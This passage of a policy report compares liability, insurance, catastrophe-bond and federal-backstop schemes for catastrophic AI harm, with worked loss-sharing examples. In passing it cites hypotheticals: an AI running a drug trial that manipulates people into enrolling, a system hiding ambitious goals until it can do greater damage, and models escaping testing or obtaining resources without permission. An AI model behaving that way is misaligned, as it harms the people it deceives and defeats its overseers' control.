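| **Who pays first** | The insurer of the site | Each insurer, up to its deductible | Each insurer, up to a fixed amount |
| **Who pays next** | Every large reactor | The Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20% | Pool Re's fund |
| **Who pays after that** | Congress decides | Nobody, above $100 billion a year | The Treasury |
| **Who repays the government** | The act does not say | Insurers, through a surcharge on commercial insurance | Pool Re, from later premiums |
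| **Does the government charge in advance?** | It once charged a fee based on each plant's power | No | Yes |

TRIA was supposed to last three years, but Congress has extended it four times. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it again, until the end of 2034, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026). The government's share of the risk has shrunk, and the Government Accountability Office found that the deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. Trout wants any government insurance for AI to have an expiry date. TRIA's history suggests that Congress would keep postponing that date while slowly reducing the subsidy.

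The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) only repays insurers for claims they owe. Many policies exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, so the programme might pay little after the worst attacks. As insurers add AI exclusions, a backstop copied from TRIA would have the same gap unless lawmakers also required insurers to offer AI cover.

### Making one developer liable, up to a limit

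Trout's 2024 proposal would apply the nuclear rules to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable. Exclusive liability means victims could not sue the businesses using its model. This would reduce litigation and keep one disaster from producing claims on dozens of policies. The law would also cap what the developer owes, to keep premiums affordable.

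Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so victims would be better off than they are now if the law set the cap well above that limit and required insurance. Trout also expects that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful.

This argument works for a start-up with $10 billion but is weaker for a company like Alphabet, which could probably pay more than $200 billion over time and would therefore gain from the cap. Weil objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap like the nuclear industry's makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, and that preventing catastrophes matters more. Weil adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody has a set of rules that would make advanced AI safe.

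Trout proposes that the government directly indemnify developers for losses too large to insure, in exchange for the survey-based fee on each training run. The argument for charging is that the government cannot credibly threaten to abandon disaster victims or a vital industry, so developers may already be getting its protection for free.

It is unclear whether developers count on a rescue. Trout thinks this requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry that seems too important to lose. The Deepwater Horizon spill suggests that help can be limited, because BP paid. But BP was solvent, and limiting help would be harder if the developer were bankrupt.

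### Making rivals pay for a failed developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal follows the example of state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover a bankrupt insurer's unpaid claims.

Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so the formula, like a levy on compute, would do little to reward developers for being careful.

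Friedman mainly hopes that developers would police one another. They could agree on audits and safety practices, with an exemption from competition law if necessary, and form mutuals to insure themselves against one another's failures, as many large American law firms do despite competing for clients. They would also have a reason to share safety tools, since a rival's accident would cost them money.

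A developer may take more risks if its rivals will pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has first. But Friedman also sees a danger in forcing a company to fail when it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or when a less scrupulous or foreign rival might buy what is left. Alternatives include setting a fixed trigger or treating the rivals' payments as a loan. Any exception for valuable companies would weaken the incentive to be careful most among developers that think they are indispensable, which are probably the largest ones.

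Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If victims can't establish that the first developer is liable, the others owe nothing.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors who are willing to lose it if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose them for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

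Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from a separate company, which keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bonds mature.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that, because the risk is new and poorly understood. The coupon on a $100 million bond would then be 10% to 14%, or $10 million to $14 million a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors became more confident.

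The coupon would include a surcharge based on an index of each developer's safety practices, so that safer developers paid less. This could give developers a strong incentive to improve those practices. If investors halved their expected loss to 1% and kept the same multiple of expected loss, the coupon on $100 million would fall by $5 million to $7 million, several times the $1 million reduction in expected loss.

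The coupons would also roughly indicate how risky investors thought each developer was. A 12% coupon could mean a 2% expected loss with a multiple of five, or a 4% expected loss with a multiple of two. Comparing developers' coupons would be more informative than reading one alone, because investors would probably apply a similar multiple to all of them. Trout and colleagues are sceptical even of these comparisons. Investors know far less than the developers do, so someone would still have to test the systems and estimate the risk. They also note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because setting aside the full amount in advance is expensive.

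Choosing the trigger is also difficult. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as a model obtaining resources without permission, would bring payment sooner, but the payout might not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's failure over the others.

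An AI disaster would probably also hurt technology shares, so investors could lose on the bonds and their other holdings at once, which rarely happens with hurricanes. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could also bet against technology shares, which would make the bonds easier to sell but more complicated to own.

### Charging for near misses

Bonds and shared contributions pay out only after a catastrophe. Weil's older proposal would make developers pay before one happens. When a smaller accident could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

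In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted the system to do this. A similar system with more ambitious goals might hide those goals until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the company compensate the volunteers and also pay for the risk of the larger catastrophe.

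Punitive damages for near misses can cover the expected harm from catastrophes only if near misses are much more common. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and a developer can pay at most $1 billion in any one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, damages of $1 billion per near miss would cover the whole expected harm. If there are only ten, damages would need to be $100 billion each, so the $1 billion the developer could pay each time would cover only 1% of the harm.

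Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The remedy would be to award punitive damages only when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

American courts would struggle to adopt the idea on their own. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so Weil expects that legislators would have to act. Trout doubts that the proposal would survive a constitutional challenge. Trout also expects juries' estimates of hypothetical catastrophes to vary so much that developers might do better to hire good lawyers than to invest in safety. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute,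 Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is. That is true, but a regulator can make one estimate for the whole industry and revise it, while each jury would have to make its own.

### A backstop prepared in stages

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop now but activate it only when there is enough data to design it. It prefers the nuclear liability structure to that of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) because federal money would come after the industry's own. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay before the government does.

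CSIS proposes first building a national database of AI incidents and having regulators map which losses insurers exclude. Only then could Congress decide how much of the gap to fill. The law would also have to define which model failures count, how large the total loss must be to trigger payment, and which official certifies it. Without those definitions, CSIS expects litigation to take up the programme's first decade.

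According to CSIS, if private insurers manage without help, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. But the promise of federal money may lead developers and insurers to take more risks long before anyone claims it. Trout and colleagues would have the government demand something in return, such as security requirements or a contribution to the cost. The government could also share summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which would help insurers set prices.

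### A $20 billion loss

Suppose one of six frontier developers causes $20 billion of damage. It can pay at most $8 billion itself. It has $500 million of insurance and, where a scheme exists, $500 million of catastrophe bonds. The other five developers must contribute up to $2 billion each, and the government pays whatever is left.

| Who pays | No scheme | Nuclear style: equal contributions | Friedman style: the responsible developer pays all it can first |
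|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurer** | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Bond investors** | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Responsible developer** | $8 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| **Five other developers** | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Government** | $0 | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| **Victims, unpaid** | $11.5 billion | $0 | $0 |

Both schemes pay the victims in full, but they affect safety very differently. Suppose the developer could take a precaution that removed a 1% yearly chance of this accident. The precaution would be worth $200 million a year to society. Ignoring any change in premiums and coupons, it would be worth $80 million a year to the developer without a scheme, because the developer would lose $8 billion in the accident. Equal contributions cut that to $20 million, so the developer would have less reason to be careful than it would without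 a scheme.

The other five developers would together gain $100 million a year from the same precaution, so they would have good reason to push for it. Nuclear operators can push one another to take precautions because they inspect each other's plants, and AI developers would need similar powers over their competitors.

The government could restore much of the developer's incentive to take precautions by charging in advance for the layer of losses it covers. With equal contributions, the government's 1% chance of paying $7 billion has an expected cost of $70 million a year. If the developer had to pay that amount as a fee, and the fee fell to zero once it took the precaution, the precaution would be worth $90 million to it.

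The contributions may not arrive when needed. At the nuclear scheme's pace, a developer would take more than six years to pay its $2 billion contribution, so the government would have to advance the money. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could crash share prices and tighten credit across the economy. If two of the five developers therefore could not pay, the government would have to cover another $4 billion.

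A loss of $200 billion would exceed what either scheme could pay. The insurer, investors and developers would pay $13 billion if contributions were equal and $19 billion if the responsible developer paid first. Taxpayers would owe more than 90% of the total in both cases.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear energy is the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges the criticism that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. It replies that its comparison is with power stations. This takes the arms race out of the comparison, but most of the differences remain, because a power station also has a fixed location and an accident there is hard to mistake for anything else.

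The closest similarity to nuclear power is that both industries have few companies. There are even fewer frontier developers than reactor sites, which makes them easier to organise but leaves fewer to pay. To raise the $15 billion that reactors would contribute, a dozen developers would each have to pay $1.25 billion, which the richest could easily afford.

It is harder to make every AI developer contribute than every reactor operator. Nobody can run an American power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the regulator knows who has to pay. No single body licenses AI models, and inspectors cannot visit every copy of an open-weight model. A foreign developer's model could cause a disaster in America even if the developer had never paid into the scheme.

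Deciding what counts as an accident is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. Exclusive liability works for reactors because instruments can detect a radioactive release and show which reactor it came from. If criminals use several AI models to plan an attack on a power grid, it may be unclear which model mattered or whether any did. Tran expects disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents need.

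In a nuclear disaster, the reactor's owner also loses the reactor. An AI developer whose model causes a disaster may be able to fix the model and keep selling it, so the developer can lose less of its own property than a nuclear operator would.

The worst case for AI may also be much larger than for nuclear power. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the nuclear cap. A nuclear-style scheme is therefore most plausible for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars and involve a named developer's own systems, such as a model that escapes during testing or a faulty coding agent. It is poorly suited to misuse of freely copied models.

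### No scheme compensates for extinction

Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. No insurance policy, fund or government guarantee can compensate for that, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Nor could they compensate for a smaller catastrophe that destroyed the courts and the government. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against these risks.

Only charges due before a catastrophe could influence a developer, such as Trout's fee for each training run or Weil's damages for near misses. Even these would fail if they reflected the full risk. Suppose a training run had a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, the expected harm would be $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the correct fee would amount to a ban, and it would be simpler for the government to forbid the run.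 If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must.
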